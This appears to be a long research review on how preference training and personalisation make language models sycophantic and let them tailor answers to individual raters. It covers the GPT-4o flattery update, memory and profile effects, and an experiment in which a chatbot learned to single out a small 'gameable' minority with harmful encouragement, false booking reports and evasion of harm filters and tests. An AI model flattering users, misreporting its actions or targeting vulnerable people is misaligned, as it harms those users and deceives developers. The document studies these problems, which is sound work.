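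On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. That can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbot with memories had no memories to use on the first day. It already had instructions on how to personalise its replies, though, so its attempts to sound personal may have been enough to make people less willing to take its advice.

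## How a model can tell raters apart

So far, giving a language model a person's background or past ratings has, on average, done little to make it more persuasive or win it more approval. But these averages may understate how much a model can gain by adapting to its raters, because they leave out what it can learn from the conversation itself and can hide a large effect on a few people.

### Agreeing with whoever is asking

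A model doesn't need prior information about a rater who has just told it what they think. It can please nearly everybody by agreeing with whoever is asking, even though each answer appeals to only one side.

The rule also needs no data about any particular person. The personalised model in PRISM-X had to learn each person's tastes from a few dozen ratings, but a model can learn this rule from every comparison in which any rater favoured agreement. It can then apply the rule to a new user's first message. This may be why preference training made the PRISM-X models more sycophantic on average, even though one of them had no information about who was rating.

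### How much people reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* gave early evidence that people reward agreement. The researchers used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. They fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the crowdworker had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

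Because agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to grade both how far each answer agrees with the user and whether the user's claim is valid. The answers come from three sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's crowdworker data, votes by users of Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which comes from annotators in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the other. In the remaining comparisons, the two were equally agreeable. The last column gives the difference between the two rates for moral and interpersonal claims graded as invalid.

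| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Difference | Difference for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points | 23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreement was appropriate. This counts against the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter people. The 23.4-point gap for Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own prompts, is worrying. But the two answers in an Arena comparison usually come from different models, so other differences between those models may explain part of the gap.

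A weak preference can still have a large effect if training is strong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that the change in how often a model agrees on a given prompt depends on how the reward model scores the possible answers to that prompt. In the simplest case, all the agreeing answers have one score and all the correcting answers have another. Exponential tilting then gives

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(b × gap)

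where b is the strength of training and the gap is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting. If raters prefer agreement 56% of the time, a reward model learns a gap of 0.24. A model that used to agree with 20% of false claims would then agree with 29% of them at a b of 2, which the training settings in PRISM-X imply, and with 74% at a b of 10. The starting point matters too. A model that used to agree with only 0.1% of false claims would reach just 1.1%, even at a b of 10.

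Real training has had mixed effects. In the 2023 study, the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers. The chosen answers were less likely to repeat a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. But this kind of sycophancy became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

The researchers also tested the reward model on 266 misconceptions, using sycophantic answers each selected from 4,096 attempts. The model scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the user's mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

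AI judges can also reward a model for agreeing with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on an AI judge's scores, using rubrics that emphasised 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the rubrics for these 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained with rubrics that emphasised the opposite of each value. The researchers chose the values because they were likely to have this effect, so the figures don't show how common the problem is.

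### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI said the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This resembles the rule of agreeing with whoever is asking, because the doubts and impulses came from each user.

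The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of a user also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that this happened broadly. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

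User approval did not reveal the update's sycophancy before release. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because users' feedback was positive.

The episode shows that a reward for approval can contribute to sycophancy in a real product. It doesn't show how much, since OpenAI published no figures and didn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes. The company also didn't report whether some kinds of user received worse answers than others.

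### What memory and profiles add

Researchers have since measured how models' behavior changes when they have information about the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of everyday chatbot use from 38 students at American colleges, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, based on Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted advice as sycophantic if it never suggested that the person had done anything wrong.

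The table shows the rate of sycophantic advice without context, and the change in percentage points when a model had the student's conversations or a memory profile summarising them.

| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
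| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Some of these increases may have little to do with the individual. The prompt that supplied the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain why short profiles often had more effect than whole conversations. Unrelated synthetic conversations also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

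Jain and colleagues found clearer signs of adaptation to the individual when they asked two of the models to explain government policies. Giving a model a student's conversations moved its explanations closer to the student's politics only if the model could infer those politics. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least roughly for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. When a model inferred the views accurately, students rated its explanations about 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to their own views on a four-point scale. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in ChatGPT. The researchers chatted as invented people who never stated their politics, and ChatGPT's later answers matched the views it had inferred.

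A stricter test is to give the model somebody else's profile, a control that PRISM-X lacked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran this test on 14 models with 3,298 messages, each written to draw inappropriate agreement with a particular fictional user. Placing that user's one-paragraph profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, from an average of roughly 22%. Another user's profile made little difference. The effect of the correct profile fell to 3.87 points when a long conversation about mathematics and science separated it from the message.

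This is good evidence that some sycophancy depends on who the user is. But the users were synthetic, and each message was designed to tempt the model, so 6.97 points is not an estimate for ordinary use. The correct profile added 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. This difference, along with the result for GPT 5.1 in the student experiment, suggests that developers can largely prevent the effect.

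*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that sycophancy depended less on the individual user. Of the questions where personalisation led to sycophancy, 57.8% showed the effect with at least three-quarters of the user profiles, and only 5.5% with a quarter or fewer. Giving a model any user profile may therefore make it more agreeable in general. The results may differ because Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message to suit one user, so another user's profile would not have fitted it.

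A model can also adapt to a user without a profile. In the same 14-model test, some messages suggested that the user would welcome disagreement, and others suggested that they wouldn't. With no other information about the user, the models agreed inappropriately with 14.0% of the users who seemed most open to disagreement and 34.2% of those who seemed least open. This 20-point gap is nearly three times the effect of the profile, but other differences in the messages' wording may have contributed to it.

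### Inferring a person's traits from their writing

People often reveal less than this about their views, so a model may have to guess them from other cues. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to tell Republicans from Democrats by their Reddit comments on non-political subjects. They used the F1 score, which is close to the share of correct answers when the two groups are equal in size, so random guessing scores about 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.61 from a person's comments in a single forum, and 0.80 when the researchers combined its most confident guesses across all of that person's forums. Comments about religion, science and health were more revealing than comments about sport or music.

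In the earlier model of imperfect prediction, the benefit of a guess about the reader depends on the square of its correlation with the truth (ρ). With two equal groups, 61% accuracy corresponds to a ρ of about 0.2, and 80% accuracy to about 0.6. So even if party determined everything about a person's taste, comments from one forum would provide about 5% of the benefit of perfect knowledge, and the longer history about 36%. Party was probably easier to guess in this sample than usual, because Lee and colleagues chose people whose comments were popular in strongly partisan forums.

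Long histories can reveal other traits. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using GPT-4o to infer personal attributes. All three were right 87% to 89% of the time about eight attributes of synthetic users, including age, income, occupation and place of birth. On real Reddit users, who averaged 450 comments each, the two more reliable methods identified age and sex correctly in 85% and 92% of cases.

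Most comments revealed very little. The new method typically based its conclusion on about 3% of a person's comments. From those comments alone, GPT-4o identified the attribute 51.9% of the time. From an equal number of random comments, it did so only 7.5% of the time, presumably because it often gave no usable answer. One ordinary prompt from a stranger likewise reveals little to a model, unless it contains a telling detail.

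Models also rely on stereotypes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six leading models three texts written in a style unusual for the writer's age, and the models misjudged the ages. Three texts are too few to estimate an error rate, but such mistakes would reduce what a model gains by tailoring its messages, because those that misjudge the reader tend to do worse than generic ones.

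Training on approval doesn't require any of these labels, however, because a model can learn directly which words in a prompt go with which ratings.

### Training on a gameable minority

Williams and colleagues showed how a model might learn to tell raters apart and use this against a few people. They trained a small chatbot, Llama 3 8B Instruct, in rounds. Another language model had written about 128,000 opening situations, each with a fictional user, and none appeared twice in a training run. In each round, the chatbot replied to thousands of these users. In most of the tasks, a second copy of Llama then rated each conversation from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.

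The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They trained the chatbot on these labels with Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which resembles direct preference optimization but needs only a good or bad label for each answer rather than a comparison between two answers. They repeated the process with the updated chatbot until ratings stopped rising.

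There were four kinds of task.

| Task | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as theft or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or reservation, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, hide the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
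| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

At first all the simulated users were gameable, meaning they would reward a bad or harmful answer. Meta had trained the chatbot to be safe, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Larger models from Google, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

Realistically, not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot would reward bad advice, so the researchers divided the users into two groups. Gameable users, who would reward it, had profiles describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' profiles said they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot singled them out and treated them about as badly as it did when they were a much larger share.

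A chatbot's advice could depend on how a user's character was described. In one example, a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose would help him get through his work shifts. A chatbot trained with users of whom 10% were gameable told him to take it when his profile described him as dependent on its guidance. When the researchers changed only his character traits, so that he was open to other ways of managing stress, it urged him not to.

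### Why 2% of users can be enough

The size of the gameable minority matters little, as an example shows. Suppose ordinary users rate honest advice 7 out of 10 and harmful encouragement 2, while gameable users rate honest advice 4 and harmful encouragement 9.

| What the chatbot does | Rating from the ordinary 98% | Rating from the gameable 2% | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 7 | 4 | 6.94 |
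| Encourages everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 7 | 9 | 7.04 |

Targeting the minority raises the average rating by only 0.10. A developer might not notice such a small change, and would take it for an improvement if they did.

But training acts on individual conversations. When the user is gameable, encouragement scores five points more than honest advice. With b at 1, the tilting formula multiplies the odds of encouragement by e^5, or about 148, so a 1% chance of encouraging the user becomes 60%. When the user is ordinary, the formula divides the odds by 148. Neither calculation depends on the proportion of gameable users.

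The proportion would matter if the model couldn't tell the users apart. Encouragement would then score 4.8 points less than honest advice on average, and training would remove encouragement for everybody. So the harm in this example depends on whether the model can recognise the minority.

A real model also needs enough examples to learn from. In a post about their work, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share of the data, just as a model can learn about Paris without Paris making up 5% of its training text. If a chatbot sent 100 million messages a day, users reacted to one in a thousand, and 2% of those reactions came from gameable people, that would still produce 2,000 examples a day.

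### What safety training, filters and tests missed

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the behaviour, one of which was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce harm, even when this data made up as much as 75% of the total.

The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. Filtering often helped, but it didn't solve the problem, and no version was clearly the best.

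The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and politics tasks, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned from the borderline ones that remained. Users gave slightly higher ratings to slightly worse advice, and the chatbot learned to give worse advice than any example it had trained on. By the end of therapy training, the filter was rejecting nearly every conversation. In the booking and advice tasks, the filter often failed to recognise the harm. It stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

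Standard tests were also poor at detecting the problem. On two tests from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and a test of toxic language, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. The test prompts didn't contain the cues that identified a gameable user, so they didn't trigger the behavior learned for those users. Adding safety data improved the scores but didn't make the therapy chatbot much less harmful, which could give a developer false confidence.

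A developer could put such cues into the test prompts. Williams and colleagues expected this to reveal much more sycophancy and toxicity, but they hadn't tried it when they published their post. The developer would also need to know which cues to include. Reading the chatbot's reasoning may not help much either. When the researchers asked it to reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

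### From simulated users to real ones

The most obvious objection is that language models playing users gave all of this feedback, and they may reward harmful encouragement more readily or more consistently than people do. Some of the situations were also artificial. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice task, users who followed harmful advice had a good experience and could reward the chatbot for it later in the same conversation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge these limitations, but note that an experiment with real users would be costly and might be unethical. They argue that their results matter as long as at least a small minority of people would give such feedback.

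That is a fair defence of the claim that targeting can happen. It doesn't show how many people are gameable or how strongly they would reward bad answers, and the amount of harm depends on both. The GPT-4o update makes some real effect more plausible, since users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably did push that model towards agreement, but it provides no evidence about a vulnerable minority.

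To answer another objection, that the profiles practically told the chatbot whom to target, the researchers ran further tests. In one, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the gameable users even faster than it had with descriptions of gullible people, so it had evidently not relied on the meaning of "gullible". In other tests, the chatbot had no profile and had to judge from the user's message. When the clues were faint, it struggled to separate the groups after one message but had no trouble after two.

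In the hardest test, gameable users and other users started with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their later replies. It gave harmful answers to 75% of the gameable users but also to 20% of the others.

These answers are only partly convincing, because half the users in the additional tests were gameable, and weak clues are much less useful when gameable users are rare. In the worked example, encouragement gains five points with a gameable user and loses five with an ordinary one, so it raises the average score only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue has to be 49 times as common among them as among everyone else to raise that probability to 50%. In the hardest test, the chatbot's harmful answers were only 3.75 times as common with gameable users. A clue of that strength would raise the probability from 2%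 to about 7%, and honest advice would still score higher on average. Williams and colleagues likewise expected the chatbot's behaviour in this test to depend on the share of gameable users.

Weaker clues are enough for milder behaviour. If a little flattery gained five points with gameable users and lost one with the rest, a clue would need to be only about ten times as common among gameable users as among the rest. Some real messages are surely that revealing. One of the fictional gamblers wrote, "I just need someone to tell me it's okay to take this risk", and a real person could easily write the same.

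The last objection is that the raters here were users, while much of RLHF relies on paid raters. Williams and colleagues agree that paid raters are harder to target, unless they talk with the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

A small panel is also less likely to include a rare type of person. If 2% of the population were gameable, a random panel of 40, about the size of InstructGPT's, would have a 45% chance of containing no gameable rater. If it did contain one, that person's hundreds of judgements could be enough for a reward model to learn from, but only if the prompts gave some clue about who was judging.

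## An estimate of how much tailoring can add

The ratio of the gain from tailoring to the gain from the best generic approach allows a rough comparison between experiments. The table covers experiments that compared tailored messages or models with good generic ones. It leaves out the GPT-4 debates because their results were measured in odds, not points.

| Experiment | Generic result | Extra gain from tailoring | Ratio |
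|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), whole conversation | 8.5 points more than no persuasion | 0.43 points | 5% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), reward model | 2.32 points more than Llama without it | 0.43 points | 19% |
| Kirk and colleagues, PRISM-X | 4.33 points more than the base model | 1.46 points | 34% |
| Tappin and colleagues, best single advertisement | More than basic information alone | 70% of the generic effect | 70% |
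| Simulated messages about light bulbs | 4.6% less energy used | 1.1 points | 24% |
| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | Donations after a generic appeal | None detected | About 0 |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | 11.1% of the bonus donated | 2.6 points | 23% |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 6.20 points more than no message | −1.37 points | None detected |
| Argyle and colleagues | Opinions moved 2.5 to 4 points | None detected | About 0 |

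### Total effects and gains from optimisation

Most of these ratios divide by a total, such as the whole effect of a persuasive message. The 19% and 34% divide by what optimisation added to a model that was already persuasive or well liked. The total is much larger than the added effect, so the same 0.43 points can be 5% of the total or 19% of what optimisation added. Hackenburg and colleagues also looked separately at conversations using the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and tailoring. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. The average gain from tailoring is about 7% of that difference.

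A campaign deciding whether to tailor its messages needs to compare the gain from tailoring with the total effect. For training, the gain from optimisation is a better comparison, because the starting model already wins some approval and the question is what further training would reward.

However, the 19% comes from two figures that are not directly comparable. The 0.43 points is an average across all methods of tailoring, most of which did not involve the reward model, while the 2.32 points comes from Llama alone. Among commercial models, the reward model added only 0.63 points, which would make the ratio 68%. The fairest comparison is between Llama with the reward model and the same system with background information added. In that comparison, the reward model adds about 1.9 points and tailoring adds another 0.9, a ratio of 47%, but the uncertainty in the 0.9 alone allows anything from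 16% to 79%.

The PRISM-X ratio depends on how people expressed their approval. Participants said they would pay $0.33 a week more for the pooled model than for the base model, and another $0.10 for the personalised one, a ratio of 30%. On a log-odds scale, which lets the odds be added like points, their choices of a favourite first answer give 42% and their final rankings roughly 13%. Without the participants who saw an error message, the gap in ratings between the personalised and pooled models was 0.4 points, or about 9% of the pooled model's advantage over the base model. Meta had already trained the base model on preferences, so all these ratios would be lower if they also counted the gain from that earlier training.

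### What a small gain implies about differences between raters

The selection formula can turn these ratios into estimates of how much the appeal of an answer varies from rater to rater. Let V be the variance of everything that appeals equally to all raters, which is var(T) + var(S). Let U be the usable rater-specific variance, ρ² × var(G), where ρ is the correlation between the model's guess about a rater's taste and the truth. The best of n answers then gains E(n) × √V without information about the rater and E(n) × √(V + U) with it. If tailoring increases the gain by a fraction R, then

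√(V + U) / √V = 1 + R

and the rater-specific share of the variance is

U / (V + U) = 1 − 1/(1 + R)²

Tailoring can add a modest gain even when U is a large share of the total variance, because the gain depends on the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. If V is 1 and U is 0.4, U makes up 29% of the total variance but raises the standard deviation by only 18%, from 1 to 1.18. Even if raters' predictable tastes contributed as much variance as everything they had in common, tailoring would add only 41%.

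This formula suits the persuasion experiment, where the reward model chose among 12 or 20 replies. PRISM-X instead trained its models with a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is closer to exponential tilting. The gain from tilting is proportional to the variance itself, so R equals U/V and the share is R/(1 + R).

| Comparison | R | Share if choosing among n answers | Share if training strength is fixed |
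|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-X, without participants who saw an error | 9% | 16% | 8% |
| Average gain from tailoring and Llama's gain from the reward model | 19% | 29% | 16% |
| PRISM-X, main result | 34% | 44% | 25% |
| Llama with the reward model, with and without background information | 47% | 54% | 32% |

The two formulas also have different implications for the correctness of the answers. When a model chooses among a fixed number of answers, it sometimes picks one because it suits the rater's taste, so the gain in correctness is multiplied by 1/(1 + R). An R of 19% reduces that gain by 16%. With a fixed training strength, tailoring doesn't reduce the gain as long as taste and correctness are independent, because the model moves further from its starting point.

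The 70% from political advertisements needs converting before it can go into the formula, because it is a ratio to a total effect. In the archive that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, choosing the best of four advertisements would account for 27% to 40% of that advertisement's effect. If that also held for the advertisements that Tappin and colleagues tested, matching people to advertisements would add about two to two and a half times as much as finding the best one. The audience-specific share of the variance would then be around 90%. That is conceivable for immigration, where the parties disagree strongly, but a poor guide to most questions that people ask a chatbot.

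U also understates how much people differ, because it counts only the differences that the model can predict. If tailoring adds 19% and ρ is 0.5, the full variance of G is four times U, or 1.6 times the variance of everything that raters share, and perfect predictions would add 62%. If the model already predicted tastes perfectly, tailoring could add no more than the 19%. The experiments don't show which case is closer to the truth, so a small gain today is weak evidence about what a better model could achieve.

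### A range for the average rater

If a model has some background facts about a rater, or a few dozen of their past ratings, tailoring probably adds between 10% and 35% to what generic optimisation achieves. About 20% is a reasonable single estimate. The bottom of the range is close to the PRISM-X result when participants who saw errors are excluded, and the top is close to the main result. The 47% for Llama is above the range, but its interval covers much of it. It is also possible that tailoring adds nothing, since the final rankings in PRISM-X showed no reliable difference between the personalised and pooled models.

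The range assumes that raters respond to tailored answers much as the participants in these experiments did, and that the tailoring is competent. The null results are compatible with this range. A 5% increase in the total effect that Hackenburg and Margetts measured would be about 0.3 points, well within their confidence interval.

In the worked example with 16 answers, shared appeal reduced the gain in correctness by 0.39. Tailoring would reduce it by a further 0.23 if it raised approval by 20%, or by a further 0.36 if it raised approval by 35%. Shared appeal therefore has the larger effect across this range, though at 35% the difference is only 0.03. This comparison depends on the illustrative value for shared appeal, which no experiment has measured.

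The range is also an average, which the chatbot that learned to target 2% of simulated users would barely have changed.

### Reasons to expect more from training

A developer can collect hundreds of judgements from each rater, far more than a political campaign or PRISM had, which should improve predictions of individual taste. In the example where tailoring adds 19%, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.7 would increase the gain to 34%.

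Raters' ignorance can also make tailoring more valuable. In the original worked example, perfect knowledge of a rater's tastes raises approval by 7%. If the rater can't tell whether an answer is correct, correctness no longer affects approval, and the same knowledge raises it by 18%. But people may have weaker tastes on subjects they know little about. For example, a rater who has never heard of a legal doctrine has no opinion about it for a model to flatter.

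The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI systems were more persuasive than human experts, show how little protection people have on such subjects. The AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Feeling that one had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones, so a rater who rewards that feeling would reward both. But the experiments didn't vary what the AI knew about the person, so they are evidence that ignorance increases shared appeal, not that it makes tailoring work better.

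The political experiments may also understate the gain from tailoring, because their chatbots had to argue for a fixed position. But in PRISM-X, the personalised and pooled models were both free to agree with people, and the personalised one still had only a small lead.

### Newer models and longer exposure

If tailoring depends on understanding the reader, better models should gain more from it. The 2026 experiments included newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the AI systems moved opinion by 13.9 points in the first two studies, but the evidence suggests that this was due to the amount of information they gave rather than better tailoring. An unconstrained AI made about 37 factual claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points.

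Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument a particular person finds most persuasive. Suppose there are five kinds of voter, and each responds to a different argument. Knowing a voter's type would help a lot if a message had room for only one argument, but a chatbot that can present all five would need that information only to keep its message short.

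If this third explanation is right, information about the reader could become less useful as models become more capable. Researchers could test this by comparing tailored and generic messages with and without a length limit. A rater who dislikes long answers would in effect impose such a limit.

Other results from these experiments also suggest that tailoring adds little. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts, though they chose their own methods, so this is only a correlation. The AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points. This shows a general advantage over people, but the same arguments may not have worked best in every group.

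The 2025 experiments compared models of different sizes more directly. A tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a 1.59-point rise in persuasion, almost four times the average gain from tailoring. Tailoring with the reward model did not appear to add more for the commercial models than for Llama, though those estimates are imprecise.

Richer information about people might matter more than a better model. When Wei and colleagues gave a chatbot live readings of people's heart rate and pupil size, the odds that an opinion moved in the chatbot's direction were 3.2 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8). Because the experiment was small, it justifies running a larger one more than raising the estimate.

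Longer exposure could help a model learn about a person, but the best test of prolonged persuasion found a very small effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

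The covert chatbot's position depended on each person's view, but the experiment had no version that ignored that view, so it can't show how much tailoring added or whether that amount grew. If eight weeks of contact had given the chatbot a powerful understanding of each person, one might expect a larger effect, though perhaps the policy seldom came up. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. This is less reassuring for training, because a paid rater has to judge whatever answers the model produces.

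*Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), which tested messages encouraging physical activity, offers weak evidence that exposure matters. Matching messages to personality made no detectable difference to ratings of individual messages, but people's overall impressions varied with how much they had been exposed to matched messages. A reward based on single answers would miss such an effect, while one based on satisfaction with the whole product might capture it. The five-day study of personalised advice offers less support for tailoring, since people warmed to all its chatbots at about the same rate.

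### Reasons to expect less from training

The experiments behind the 10% to 35% range gave a model background facts or a person's past ratings as well as what that person wrote. A standard reward model has only the prompt and the answer, so its guess is usually much weaker. In the example where tailoring adds 19% at ρ = 0.5, it would add 7% at ρ = 0.3 and 3% at ρ = 0.2.

The range leaves out what a model gains when a prompt states the rater's opinion, because the generic models in these experiments could read such prompts too.

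Paid raters also have instructions, which should make their judgements more alike. If the instructions halved the standard deviation of raters' individual tastes, the usable variance would fall to a quarter of its original size, and a gain of 19% would fall to about 5%. Instructions can't remove tastes that raters don't notice in themselves, but they do discourage raters from choosing an answer just because it agrees with their own views.

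For paid raters who judge strangers' prompts under detailed instructions, tailoring therefore probably adds a few per cent at most. For users who rate answers to their own questions, it might add 3% to 7% when the prompt gives only faint clues to what they want to hear, and considerably more when the prompt makes it clear. The estimate of 10% to 35% applies best to products that also keep a profile or history of each user and train on that user's ratings.

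## Choosing and using a pool of raters

A developer can change who judges a model's answers, how many people judge them, what they can check and how training combines their verdicts. These choices affect different parts of approval. Using more raters, and more varied ones, weakens the influence of any one person's tastes (G). Using raters who can spot errors strengthens the reward for correctness (T) and so weakens the influence of shared appeal (S). Having someone other than the prompt's author judge the answer reduces the reward for tailoring it to the author.

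### What rater pools look like

Early pools were small. Ouyang and colleagues recruited about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI, and kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with people doing the work full time. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed what five companies had published about the raters behind six families of models. About half of InstructGPT's contractors lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, and three-quarters were under 35. Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers all lived in the United States. The company mainly picked the most prolific workers and didn't screen them for agreement with one another.

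Companies have since disclosed much less. Chalkidis found no further information about raters in OpenAI's documents from GPT-4 onwards. For later Claude models, Anthropic described the tasks but said little about the workers except that several data-work platforms manage them. The best evidence about recent practice therefore comes from open datasets, which may not resemble the companies' private ones.

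Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used one of the largest pools, collecting judgements from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to prompts about gender. The table compares these pools with others, using figures from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* for Anthropic, PRISM and Community Alignment.

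| Pool | Raters | Work per rater | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 | More than 800 prompts on average | Usually 1 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 | About 1,500 comparisons on average | 1 |
| PRISM, 2024 | 1,500 | 19 comparisons (median) | 1 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | More than 6,400 | Roughly 20 to 30 comparisons on average | 3 to 5 |
| Ali and colleagues, 2025 | 1,095 | 5 answers | About 3 |
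| Community Alignment, 2025 | 3,603 | 67 comparisons (median) | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The open pools have grown, and each rater contributes a smaller share of the ratings, but the variety of raters has grown more slowly. *PLURAL* (2026), which describes another multi-country dataset, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries and lacking diversity of values. Community Alignment covers five countries and paid its annotators $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

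### What agreement between raters measures

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 items. If approval follows a bell curve, such rates reveal how much of it raters have in common. Let c be the share of the variance in approval that comes from T and S rather than from G and noise. Two raters then prefer the same answer with probability

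1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

Agreement of 72.6% implies that c is about 0.65, and agreement of 80% implies that it is about 0.81. In the worked example, two perfectly consistent raters would agree 83% of the time. Noise would lower that to 72.6% if its variance were two and a half times that of G. A developer can separate noise from consistent differences between raters by asking some raters to judge the same pair again on another day.

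Forcing raters to choose one option also creates apparent disagreement. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that raters who find the same two options reasonable may still pick different ones. Letting raters mark every reasonable option would show this. They also tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge that looked best by the usual method, which assumes one correct label per comment, performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by a method that allowed for several.

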